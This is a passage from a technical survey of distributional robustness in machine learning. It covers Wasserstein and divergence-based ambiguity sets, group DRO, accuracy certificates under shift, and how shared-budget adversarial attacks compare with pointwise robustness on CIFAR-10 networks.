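sup E_Q[ℓ(z)] over all Q with W_c(Q, P) ≤ ρ = inf over λ ≥ 0 of {λρ + E_P[φ_λ(z)]}.

To see why, let V(ρ) be the worst-case loss for budget ρ. Mixing two plans half and half averages their transport costs and their losses, so V is concave. Some straight line therefore touches the graph of V at ρ and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is the λ that makes the bound exact, so λ is the rate at which extra budget raises the worst-case loss.

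The formula can be checked on the two-weight example with order 1. Moving mass across the boundary gains 1 in loss and costs 2λ from the nearer input or 20λ from the farther one. The expression to minimise is

1.5λ + ½ max(0, 1 − 2λ) + ½ max(0, 1 − 20λ).

It is lowest at λ = 0.05, where it equals 0.075 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.525, matching the 52.5 per cent found directly. At this λ, the penalty for moving mass from the farther input exactly equals the gain, which is why the worst plan moves only some of that mass.

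### Training with a price on movement

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used the dual to train neural networks. Training for a prescribed budget ρ is intractable for deep networks, so they fix λ and minimise the average of φ_λ over the training examples. A high price means little movement and therefore little robustness. Each training step has two parts:

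- Starting from a training example z, gradient ascent looks for the z′ that maximises ℓ(θ; z′) − λc(z′, z). Their experiments used 15 ascent steps.
- The parameters θ then move a little in the direction that lowers the loss at z′.

This is adversarial training in which the altered example pays for the distance it moves, instead of stopping at a fixed radius.

Gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum where z′ is not the worst example. Sinha and colleagues rule this out by assuming the loss is smooth: when the input changes by some distance, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L times that distance. The upward curvature of the loss is then at most L. If the cost has a curvature of at least 1, subtracting λ times the cost adds a downward curvature of at least λ. When λ is greater than L, the difference therefore curves downwards everywhere and has only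 one maximum.

Networks with ReLU units fail the smoothness condition because their gradients jump at the kinks, and finding the worst perturbation for them is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues instead used exponential linear units, which have no kink. With a smooth loss and a large enough penalty on perturbations, their method approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but it took five to ten times as long to run.

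The same quantities give a certificate. With high probability over the draw of n training examples, every θ, ρ and λ satisfies

sup E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] over all Q with W_c(Q, P) ≤ ρ is at most λρ + (average of φ_λ over the training examples) + ε_n.

P is the true distribution here, so the bound covers inputs nobody has collected. The term ε_n allows for sampling error. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows with the complexity of the model class. For a given λ, the bound is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of the moves the ascent makes on the training set.

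In practice the certificate is weaker than this suggests. Sinha and colleagues admit that ε_n may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out when they plot the certificate, so the plotted curve estimates the population bound but doesn't prove it. The dual also applies directly to a fixed test set without ε_n, but the result then covers only shifts of that test set.

The first experiment used points in the plane, labelled as inside or outside a circle, with 70 per cent inside. Ordinary training and training on one-step gradient attacks both produced lopsided boundaries. The new method, with smooth units, produced an almost circular boundary and pushed it outwards, away from the larger class. The certificate without ε_n was close to the measured worst-case loss near the level of robustness reached in training.

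On MNIST, all five training methods reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on unaltered test digits. Under iterated gradient attacks in both the L₂ and L∞ norms, the network trained with the penalty on movement made fewer errors than the others when the changes were small, but did worse than them under large attack budgets. Training for large budgets requires a penalty so low that the single-peak argument no longer applies. Even at the penalty used for the main experiment, the argument applied to only 98 per cent of the training images.

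### Reweighting the inputs that already occur

An f-divergence ball leaves every input where it is and changes how often it occurs. Let r(z) = Q(z)/P(z) be the factor by which Q raises or lowers the weight of z. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence is

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r(z))].

Setting f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. An input with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q, because Q only reweights P.

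In the simplest reweighting set, the only restriction is that r is at most 1/α. The set then contains every subpopulation that holds at least a share α of the mass. Suppose a classifier has an average error of 5 per cent and α is a tenth. All the errors fit into a subpopulation that holds a tenth of the mass, and they fill half of it, so the worst-case error is 50 per cent. For an average error e, the general formula is

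worst-case error = min(1, e/α).

This function never falls as e rises, so a classifier with a lower average error never has a higher worst-case error than its rival, although the two can tie at 100 per cent. Someone who wants the lowest worst-case error can therefore pick the classifier with the lowest average error.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that f-divergence balls in general have this property. It arises because the 0–1 loss takes only two values. An adversary who may reweight inputs freely gives more weight to the errors and less to the correct answers, so only the total mass of the errors matters. With a chi-squared budget κ that isn't too large, the worst-case error is the average error plus √κ times the standard deviation of the loss:

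e + √(κe(1 − e)).

For κ = 0.5, an average error of 5 per cent becomes 20.4 per cent, and 10 per cent becomes 31.2 per cent. The order of the two classifiers stays the same.

Training uses a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as the logistic loss, because the 0–1 loss has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues show that the problem remains with this substitute. If the model can represent any function and the data are unlimited, DRO with such a ball has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier for P. For a limited model with a single real-valued output, every stationary point of the reweighted objective is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. They conclude that the method still fits the training distribution and is also more sensitive to outliers.

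The two methods can still produce different classifiers, because a steeper loss can lead a limited model to different parameters, as it did in their experiments with linear models. Reweighted training had a higher ordinary test error than standard training on all eight data sets, from 15.4 against 15.3 per cent on census records to 30.8 against 25.2 per cent on satellite images. Their theorem implies that its worst-case error over the ball wasn't lower on any of them either. The objection also applies only to classification. In regression, training and testing can use the same squared loss, and reweighting can then reduce the worst-case test loss.

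### Changing the mix of known groups

An adversary who can gather errors from anywhere in the data can create worse shifts than most that occur in practice. Suppose there are ten clinics of equal size. Classifier A errs on 5 per cent of all patients, all at one clinic, and classifier B errs on 6 per cent of patients at every clinic. If the adversary can make any tenth of the patients the whole population, the worst-case error is 50 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. If the adversary can change only the mix of clinics, A's worst-case error is still 50 per cent but B's falls to 6 per cent, which makes B the more robust classifier.

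Hu and colleagues proposed this kind of restriction as a remedy. The designer sorts the training data into groups, and the ambiguity set lets the groups' proportions change while the distribution within each group stays fixed. With classes as the groups, training against this set on the census records raised the ordinary error from 15.3 to 18.7 per cent and lowered the worst-case error over changes in the class proportions from 30.4 to 19.1 per cent. On a data set of letters, the ordinary error rose from 14.3 to 19.3 per cent and the worst-case error fell from 36.6 to 22.5 per cent. On the satellite images, the ordinary error rose from 25.2 to 32.2 per cent and the worst-case error stayed at about 39.5 per cent.

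Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, took the idea to large networks and allowed every possible mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group. The objective reduces to

min over θ of the largest group loss.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and multiplies each parameter update by the weight of the example's group. It takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training.

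They tested it on three data sets in which some attribute correlates with the label but is irrelevant to it. In Waterbirds, which they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. A model that relies on the attribute does well on average but badly on the group in which the usual pairing fails.

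| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, default settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, default settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With default settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. A large network can fit every training example, including those in the rare groups, so every group's loss approaches zero and minimising the largest one has little effect. The network then does badly on the rare groups at test time because it has memorised their few training examples. Stopping training early, or adding a strong penalty on large weights, prevents the perfect fit. The network then has to accept a higher loss on some groups to lower it on others, and group DRO favours the group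 with the highest loss. The weight penalty worked on the two image tasks but not on MultiNLI.

Even with the penalty, small groups overfit more than large ones. On Waterbirds, the accuracy of the smallest group fell by 15.4 points between training and testing, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added to each group's loss a term inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, which gives the small groups more weight in training. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

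A simpler remedy is to draw examples from every group equally often. After tuning each method separately, Sagawa and colleagues found that equal sampling achieved most of group DRO's gain over ordinary training on the image tasks. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7 per cent with ordinary training, 88.0 with equal sampling and 91.4 with group DRO. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 47.8, 83.3 and 88.9. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ordinary training, at 64.8 per cent against 66.4, while group DRO reached 77.7.

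Equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, although some groups are harder to learn than others. If the loss is convex in θ, some choice of weights always reproduces the DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and a non-convex loss in which no weights do. The DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising any weighted average gives 1.0.

The method requires someone to foresee the relevant groups and label every training example with its group. A waterbird in a snowy car park belongs to none of the four groups, so the guarantee does not cover it. The networks also lost between 1.4 and 3.5 points of average accuracy in the tuned comparison, which is a real drawback if the mix of groups never changes.

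A causal model is another way to keep an ambiguity set realistic. Such a model describes how each variable depends on its causes, for instance how a patient's age affects the chance that a doctor orders a scan. Limiting how far the parameters in its equations may change defines a set of distributions, which Thams and co-workers (2022) call a parametric robustness set. "Parametric" refers to these parameters, which describe the population, not to the classifier's weights θ, so these sets belong to distributional robustness.

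### Certifying accuracy after a shift

Group accuracies on a test set are estimates and cover only the groups someone has listed. A certificate bounds the accuracy on every distribution in a specified set. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) obtain one in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* by adding random noise to each input before classifying it, much as randomized smoothing does for single predictions.

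Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For two inputs at distance d with the same label, the noise distributions overlap, so the chances of a correct answer differ by at most

ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1.

Now match the inputs of P with those of Q by the cheapest transport plan. The difference in overall accuracy is at most the average of ψ(d) over the matched pairs. Because ψ is concave, this average is no greater than ψ of the average distance. If the order-1 Wasserstein distance is at most ε, then

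accuracy under Q ≥ accuracy under P − ψ(ε).

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy classifier is right on 90 per cent of inputs from P. If inputs move by 0.25 on average, ψ is 0.197, and accuracy is guaranteed to stay above 70 per cent. If they move by 0.5, the guarantee falls to about 52 per cent.

The certificate requires no assumption about the network's smoothness. Earlier Wasserstein bounds used a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input and is very large for deep networks. The new certificate also takes little computation, because one noisy copy of each test input is enough to estimate average accuracy. As with other smoothing methods, it covers only the classifier that adds the noise. The subtracted amount depends on σ and ε but not on the classifier, so among classifiers with the same noise, the one with the highest noisy accuracy under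 P always has the highest certified accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues can also measure distance by something other than pixel values. A noticeable change in colour balance moves an image a long way in L₂ norm, but a few numbers can describe it. They therefore add the noise to those numbers and define the distance between two images as the size of the colour change that turns one into the other. If no colour change can do this, the distance is infinite, so the colour certificate does not cover lens blur, for example. The method requires that two changes in a row be equivalent to a single change whose numbers are the sums of theirs. On CIFAR-10, they certified accuracy under shifts in colour, in hue, and in brightness and saturation. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than the accuracy they measured for an unprotected network under random shifts of the same kind.

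Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, built a certificate on the Hellinger distance between two distributions, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Their method treats the model as a black box, requires only that the loss is bounded, and handles data sets as large as ImageNet. They describe their ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate of its kind.

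A short calculation shows how a bound can need so little information. Let e be the error under P, e′ the error under Q, and H the Hellinger distance. Reducing each distribution to two outcomes, right and wrong, can only increase the overlap, which gives

√(ee′) + √((1 − e)(1 − e′)) ≥ 1 − H².

With e = 5 per cent and H = 0.1, the error under Q is at most 12.9 per cent. The only property of the classifier that this bound uses is its error rate, so the bound is the same whether the errors all fall on one clinic or are spread evenly. It also becomes useless if new cameras change every photograph, because the old and new distributions then have no overlap and H equals 1. The Wasserstein distance remains informative in that case because it measures how far the photographs moved.

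Anyone relying on one of these certificates at a new hospital still needs a reason to believe that its patients fall within the set.

### Shifts in the tasks given to a language model

Recent theory applies ambiguity sets to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. The reference distribution is then over tasks. Pretraining draws tasks from a distribution π, but users' tasks may come from a different distribution μ.

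Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study regression tasks of varying difficulty. They compare the trained transformer with the best possible predictor for π, which uses Bayes' rule to combine the examples in the prompt with what pretraining has made likely. If the function to be learned never exceeds R in size, the transformer's average squared error on μ, beyond unavoidable noise, is at most

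4R√((χ²(μ, π) + 1)S) + 2B.

S is the amount by which the transformer's average error on the pretraining tasks exceeds that of the best predictor. B is the best predictor's error on tasks from μ, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. If users only bring a kind of task that made up a tenth of pretraining, χ² + 1 equals 10, and the part of the bound that contains S is √10 (about 3.2) times as large as it would be without a shift. A larger transformer with more pretraining data can make S as small as desired. Ma and colleagues control B separately for every task that π can produce, so the shift doesn't slow the rate at which B falls as prompts get longer.

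The divergence is infinite if users bring tasks that π never produces, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, a preprint, use a Wasserstein ball instead, which can include new tasks. They analyse a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention on linear regression tasks with d coefficients. Apart from a remainder that shrinks as 1/N, a shift of size ρ adds at most

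C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N

to the expected loss, where m is the size of each attention head, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For a fixed tolerance, they conclude, the shift that a model can withstand grows at least as fast as √m. In simulations with m between 4 and 1,024, it grew roughly as m to the power 0.45.

The title claims more than this evidence supports. An upper bound that falls as m grows does not prove that the loss falls. Zhang and colleagues also show that the trained model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method whose formula doesn't contain m, so the factor √(d/m) depends on a further bound in their proof. They tested 21 pretrained language models with between 0.1 and 7 billion parameters and describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative. The tests also suggested that size can make a model more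 robust only if the model is already capable of in-context learning.

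## Does robustness at every test input give robustness over the distribution?

RobustBench and the verification competition measure robust accuracy under a separate limit on how far each test input can move, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits the movement of the distribution as a whole. The two limits are equivalent only when the ball has order infinity. For any finite order, a network can withstand every change of size ε at every test input and still lose most of its accuracy to a distribution shift of size ε.

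### A separate limit for every input

A distribution Q lies within ε of P in the Wasserstein distance of order infinity if some transport plan turns P into Q without moving any mass farther than ε. Labels stay fixed. The worst case over this ball is an average of per-input worst cases:

sup E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] over all Q with W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε = E_P[sup ℓ(θ; x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε].

The proof has two halves:

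- The left side can't exceed the right. Under any allowed plan, mass that starts at x ends somewhere within ε of x, where the loss is at most the highest loss in the ball around x. Averaging over x gives the right side.
- The left side can't fall short of the right either. Moving every input to the worst point in its own ball, or as close to the worst as one likes, is an allowed plan.

Under the 0–1 loss, the right side is 1 minus the robust accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore distributionally robust optimisation for this one ambiguity set. Bai, Jiang and colleagues build on this equivalence in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) and trace it to a 2017 workshop paper by Staib and Jegelka.

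### One budget for all inputs

For a finite order p, the plan only has to keep the average p-th power of the distance at most εᵖ. A plan that moves nothing farther than ε meets this condition, so the ball of order p contains the ball of order infinity with the same radius. The ball of order p also contains distributions in which some inputs have moved farther than ε while others have moved less.

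Staib and Jegelka observed that sharing the budget across inputs makes an attack strictly stronger than a pointwise one. Suppose a pointwise attack leaves some inputs correctly classified. An attacker with a shared budget can use those inputs' combined share to move only some of their mass, but farther. This pushes at least a small part of it across the decision boundary, if the boundary lies at a finite distance.

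Suppose five correctly classified inputs have equal mass and lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from the boundary, and the budget is 2. An input that reaches the boundary counts as an error.

- With order infinity, only the inputs at distances 1 and 2 can reach the boundary. Accuracy falls to 60 per cent.
- With order 2, the squared distances may average 4, so they may add up to 20. Moving the three nearest inputs uses 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The next would cost 16, and the remaining 6 pays for 37.5 per cent of its mass. Accuracy falls to 32.5 per cent, or to 40 per cent if an input's mass can't be split.
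- With order 1, the distances may add up to 10, which is exactly 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. Accuracy falls to 20 per cent.

The best plan always takes inputs in order of the perturbation needed to misclassify them, smallest first. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, identify this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited capacity with the most valuable items and may take only part of the last one. Only the last input ever needs splitting. Splitting it makes a visible difference with five inputs, but with 10,000 test images it changes accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

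The order-p result depends on the whole distribution of robust radii, not just the share above ε, which determines robust accuracy. Two classifiers with the same robust accuracy can therefore differ widely under a shared budget, and a classifier with higher robust accuracy can do worse than one with lower, as these three examples with a budget of 2 show.

| Distances to the boundary | Accuracy, order infinity (%) | Accuracy, order 2 (%) | Accuracy, order 1 (%) |
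|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 60 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 1, 2, 10, 10, 10 | 60 | 57 | 46 |
| 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 80 | 37.8 | 20 |

The classifier in the last row has the highest robust accuracy because four of its inputs are misclassified only under perturbations slightly larger than the per-input limit. An attacker whose budget is shared across inputs can perturb some of these four enough by leaving the others unchanged.

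Pointwise robustness at a larger radius does limit the damage. If the classifier is right at every input and every radius is at least r, each unit of mass that becomes an error costs at least rᵖ. The whole budget is εᵖ, so the worst-case error is at most

(ε/r)ᵖ.

Keeping this below 5 per cent requires a radius of about 4.5ε for order 2 and 20ε for order 1. With ε = 8/255, those radii are about 36/255 and 160/255, much larger than the 8/255 at which RobustBench tests its main list of networks.

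### Measuring accuracy under a shared budget

Bai and colleagues say that until 2023, even researchers who trained networks against distributional threats tested them with pointwise attacks. Their 2023 paper gives an attack for finite orders. It starts from an approximation for small budgets, in which the worst-case loss rises by ε times an average of the gradient sizes over the data. This average is the ordinary mean for order infinity and the root mean square for order 2.

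The same calculation shows how far to move each image. With order infinity, every image moves by ε, and if that distance is measured in the L∞ norm, the attack is the familiar one that shifts every pixel according to the sign of the gradient. With order 2, each image moves a distance proportional to the size of its gradient. If two images have gradients of size 1 and 7, the root mean square is 5, so they move by 0.2ε and 1.4ε. The loss then rises at a rate of 5, compared with 4, the ordinary mean, when both images move by ε.

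Bai and colleagues repeated such steps 50 times on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The choice of loss mattered a great deal.

| Attack | Mean accuracy, L∞ budget 8/255 (%) | Mean accuracy, L₂ budget 1/2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| Order 2, cross-entropy loss | 61.32 | 74.62 |
| Order 2, margin-ratio loss | 79.00 | 78.69 |
| Order 2, margin-ratio loss that ignores errors | 45.46 | 61.69 |

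True accuracy under order 2 can't exceed true accuracy under the pointwise threat, because every pointwise attack is also allowed under order 2. The 61.32 and 79.00 per cent in the L∞ column therefore come from weak attacks and overstate the networks' robustness. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps rising as a misclassified image moves farther past the boundary, so an attack that follows it wastes budget on images that are already wrong. The margin-ratio loss takes the correct label's score minus the highest other score, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Setting this loss to zero for misclassified images frees the budget for the others, and mean accuracy drops 12 to 14 points below the pointwise figure.

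Even this attack used much of the budget inefficiently. Le and colleagues split the problem into the two parts seen in the five-input example. They first search for a nearby error for each correctly classified image by following gradients towards several other labels. Once the label changes, they repeatedly halve the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one to find an error closer to the original image. They then use a linear program to choose which images to move.

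Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 networks tested, order-2 accuracy at 8/255 is 45.6 per cent under the 2023 attack and 29.5 per cent under the new one. Three of the ten networks show how much the order matters. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks.

| CIFAR-10 network, L∞ budget 8/255 | Unaltered images (%) | Order infinity (%) | Order 2 (%) | Order 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
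| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.82 | 42.57 | 28.53 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.84 | 38.32 | 24.87 |
| WideResNet-28-10, trained by Xu and co-workers | 93.69 | 65.84 | 40.76 | 27.69 |

WideResNet-94-16, which tops RobustBench's main list, loses more than half its accuracy under order 2. Of the other two networks, the WideResNet-70-16 is five points ahead under the pointwise threat but two to three points behind under both shared budgets, a reversal like the one in the invented example. All of these figures are upper bounds, so a better search could still change the ranking.

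Bai and colleagues also estimate robustness without running a full attack, by comparing average losses. Suppose the average loss is 0.4 on all images and 2.4 on the misclassified ones, and the worst allowed shift raises the overall average to 0.9. That is a quarter of the way from 0.4 to 2.4, so about three quarters of the original accuracy should remain. For 100 images and a very large network, the estimate took 1.46 seconds, compared with 2,369 for AutoAttack. It is reliable only for small budgets. At 8/255, the estimate, which is meant to be a lower bound, exceeded the measured value for some networks, so it can't serve as a certificate there.

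### A lower worst-case loss can mean more errors

Errors under attack can be counted directly, but training has to minimise a smooth loss. Le and colleagues found that only losses equivalent to the 0–1 loss rank classifiers in the same order by worst-case loss as by worst-case error, whatever the data, the budget and the classifiers. Such a loss has one value for right answers and a higher one for wrong answers, and the difference is the same for every label. Cross-entropy fails this condition because it also depends on the classifier's confidence.

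In a task with two labels, classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 52.5 per cent on every possible input, so it never errs. Its cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.525, or 0.644, under every shift. Under the worst allowed shift, classifier B gives the correct label a probability of 47.5 per cent on four fifths of the inputs and 99 per cent on the rest. Its worst-case loss is 0.8 · 0.744 + 0.2 · 0.010, or about 0.597. Minimising worst-case cross-entropy would therefore select B, even though B errs on 80 per cent of inputs after the shift.

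Le and colleagues prove that the contrast can be arbitrarily extreme at every order, including infinity, so the problem also affects pointwise adversarial training. Their proof can use any classifiers and any data, and the contrast is less extreme in trained networks. They compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the full test set and highlight one of the eight that had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the first at every order they tried. They produced complete reversals with real networks only by picking single images as the reference distribution.

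A bound on cross-entropy still limits the error rate. Every error has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.693, so a worst-case loss of 0.07 allows an error rate of at most about 10 per cent. This limit on the error rate is already useless at losses well below those of A and B.

### Training against a shared budget

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, used the order-2 attack to build a defence. They extended TRADES, a method that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on an original image and on an altered copy. They used the attack to generate the altered copies.

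A shared budget is awkward to apply in training because each 512-image batch's share depends on the gradients of the whole training set, which change with every update. The method estimates the overall size of these gradients from a random tenth of the training images, and gives each batch a budget in proportion to the size of its own gradients.

They applied it to five networks that already had good pointwise robustness, for at most 20 passes through the original CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracies before and after, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

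| How the network was first trained | Unaltered images (%) | Pointwise attack (%) | Order-2 attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, TRADES | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Original images, data filtering | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Added external images | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Added synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
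| Added synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Order-2 accuracy rose for all five networks, and the average gap between the two kinds of accuracy shrank from 16.4 to 10.7 points. According to the abstract, the method maintains pointwise robustness, but pointwise accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points in three of the networks, which accounts for part of the narrowing. All five also lost accuracy on unaltered images. Bai and colleagues suggest that training from scratch on both threats together might avoid the pointwise losses, but it would require much more computation.

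The gains also depend on the 2023 attack, which was used for both training and evaluation. Le and colleagues ran a newer attack on the original versions of the two networks trained on synthetic images and found order-2 accuracies of about 35 per cent, rather than 52 or 53. They did not test the fine-tuned versions. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to the 2023 attack, just as some of the improvement in Bastani and colleagues' digit classifier was specific to the L-BFGS attack used to train it.

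In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) look for a better adversary for Sinha and colleagues' version of the order-2 problem, which penalizes movement. A penalty large enough to guarantee that the adversary's objective has a single peak keeps the altered examples so close to the originals that training hardly differs from ordinary training.

At lower prices, gradient ascent can get stuck, and it can also waste movement. In one of their examples, separate searches take the input (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the input (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), with a total squared distance of 36.6. If the inputs exchange destinations, the altered data are the same but the total is only 28.0. The optimal adversary never leaves such a saving unused, a property called cyclical monotonicity. The paper has two ways of enforcing it:

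- Multi-start ascent repeatedly lets each input in a batch take over the destination of any other input, if that gives a higher loss after subtracting the price of the move.
- The convex-map method trains a second network to output the destinations and builds it as the gradient of a convex function, which guarantees the property.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack with an L₂ budget of 0.5 was 50.3 per cent for standard adversarial training, 54.5 for multi-start ascent and 57.7 for the convex map. The new methods took about six times as long as standard adversarial training. These image tests use a pointwise attack, so they do not measure how much either method improves accuracy under a shared budget. The networks are also not among the most robust available, since the RobustBench networks in the 2023 comparison averaged 75.8 per cent at the same budget. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues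 left out the additional techniques that leading networks use, which they regard as compatible with their methods.

### Who could move budget from one input to another?

One objection is that a real attacker often can't share a budget across inputs. Someone who alters one user's photograph too slightly for anyone to notice can't then make a larger change to another user's photograph, because whether a person notices depends on the size of each change, not the average over all users. For this attacker, the pointwise threat is the right one, and order-2 accuracy is too pessimistic.

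Large moves may also change an input's true label. The mathematical formulation rules out changes to the recorded label, but an altered picture can still look like something else. The search by Le and colleagues can move an image by up to four times the budget, or 32 brightness levels per pixel when the budget is 8/255. Nobody checked whether people would still give the resulting images their original labels. A limit on each move, in addition to the shared budget, would answer this part of the objection. In the first five-input example, a limit of 3 per input keeps order-1 accuracy at 40 per cent instead of 20.

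Some attackers have a limited amount of effort to divide among inputs. A spammer, for example, spends time on every message rewritten to get past a filter and wants as many messages as possible to get through. The best strategy is to rewrite the messages that need the fewest changes and drop the rest, as in the knapsack solution. A limit on the average change across all messages describes this threat better than a limit on the change to each message.

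The other defence of the finite-order model is that it describes uncertainty rather than an attacker. Bai and colleagues connect it with Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for not knowing the probabilities, which in their account concerns how well a data set describes reality. A hospital might know roughly how much its new cameras change images on average without knowing which images change most. It could then justify a limit on the average change, but not on the change to every image.

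However, the worst distribution in the ball moves each chosen image straight to its nearest error, which drift does not aim to do. Random or systematic changes of the same average size would usually do far less harm, because random noise rarely crosses a boundary in high dimensions. When the change is natural, an order-2 figure is therefore best read as a lower bound, which holds only if the change is within the budget.

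### From test images to later ones

Robust accuracy on the test set can also differ from robust accuracy on the inputs the model receives in use. If both sets of inputs come from the same population, robust accuracy on 10,000 randomly chosen test images is within about one percentage point of the population's figure, with 95 per cent confidence, provided those images were not used to train or choose the model.

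Robust accuracy on the training images does not give this assurance, although Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images for their networks. Bai and colleagues derive a bound from the Wasserstein distance between a sample of N inputs and its population, but it gives little assurance for images. The expected distance is at most a constant times N^(−1/n), where n is the number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and N is 50,000, so the factor N^(−1/n) is 0.996. Halving it would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. They mention later work by Gao that avoids this dependence on dimension under additional assumptions.

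A change in the population can alter robust accuracy even if ordinary accuracy stays the same. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, illustrate this with images whose pixels have independent, uniformly random brightness between 0 and 1. Suppose the label depends on whether the first pixel is brighter than one half. The best classifier makes no errors, and with an L∞ budget ε an attacker can change its answer on a share 2ε of the images. Now suppose the label depends on whether the average brightness exceeds one half. The best classifier still makes no errors, but the average of many independent pixels is nearly always close to one half. With d pixels, the attacker succeeds on a share of at least

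1 − 1/(4dε²).

For 3,072 pixels and ε = 8/255, the attacker's success rate is 6.3 per cent in the first case and at least 91.7 per cent in the second. A one-to-one transformation of the images turns one problem into the other.

The same effect appears in a milder form on real data. Ding and colleagues rounded every pixel of the MNIST digits to black or white, which hardly changes how they look. A network trained for certified robustness on the rounded digits had a certified error of 3.0 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent for one trained by the same method on the original digits. They tested each network on the version it was trained on, so an unfamiliar test set does not explain the difference. They also found that gamma correction, which adjusts brightness, changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and concluded that how robust a network can be may depend on the light in which the pictures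 were taken.

New inputs from a natural shift are not altered copies of the old ones, so they generally lie outside the balls that pointwise certificates cover. Whether pointwise robustness still helps has to be tested. Taori et al. (2020) compared many ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

The experiments of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues on CIFAR-10 are consistent with that. Besides attacking their networks, they tested them on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two independently collected test sets with the same ten classes, and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity.

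| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | Multi-start ascent | Convex map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 93.12 | 90.05 | 91.39 | 91.41 |
| AutoAttack, L₂ budget 0.5 | 0.20 | 50.26 | 54.47 | 57.71 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 87.12 | 80.28 | 82.23 | 82.56 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 83.14 | 76.81 | 78.45 | 80.12 |
| Mildest corruptions | 91.50 | 87.15 | 89.34 | 89.20 |
| Most severe corruptions | 68.41 | 70.12 | 74.51 | 73.95 |

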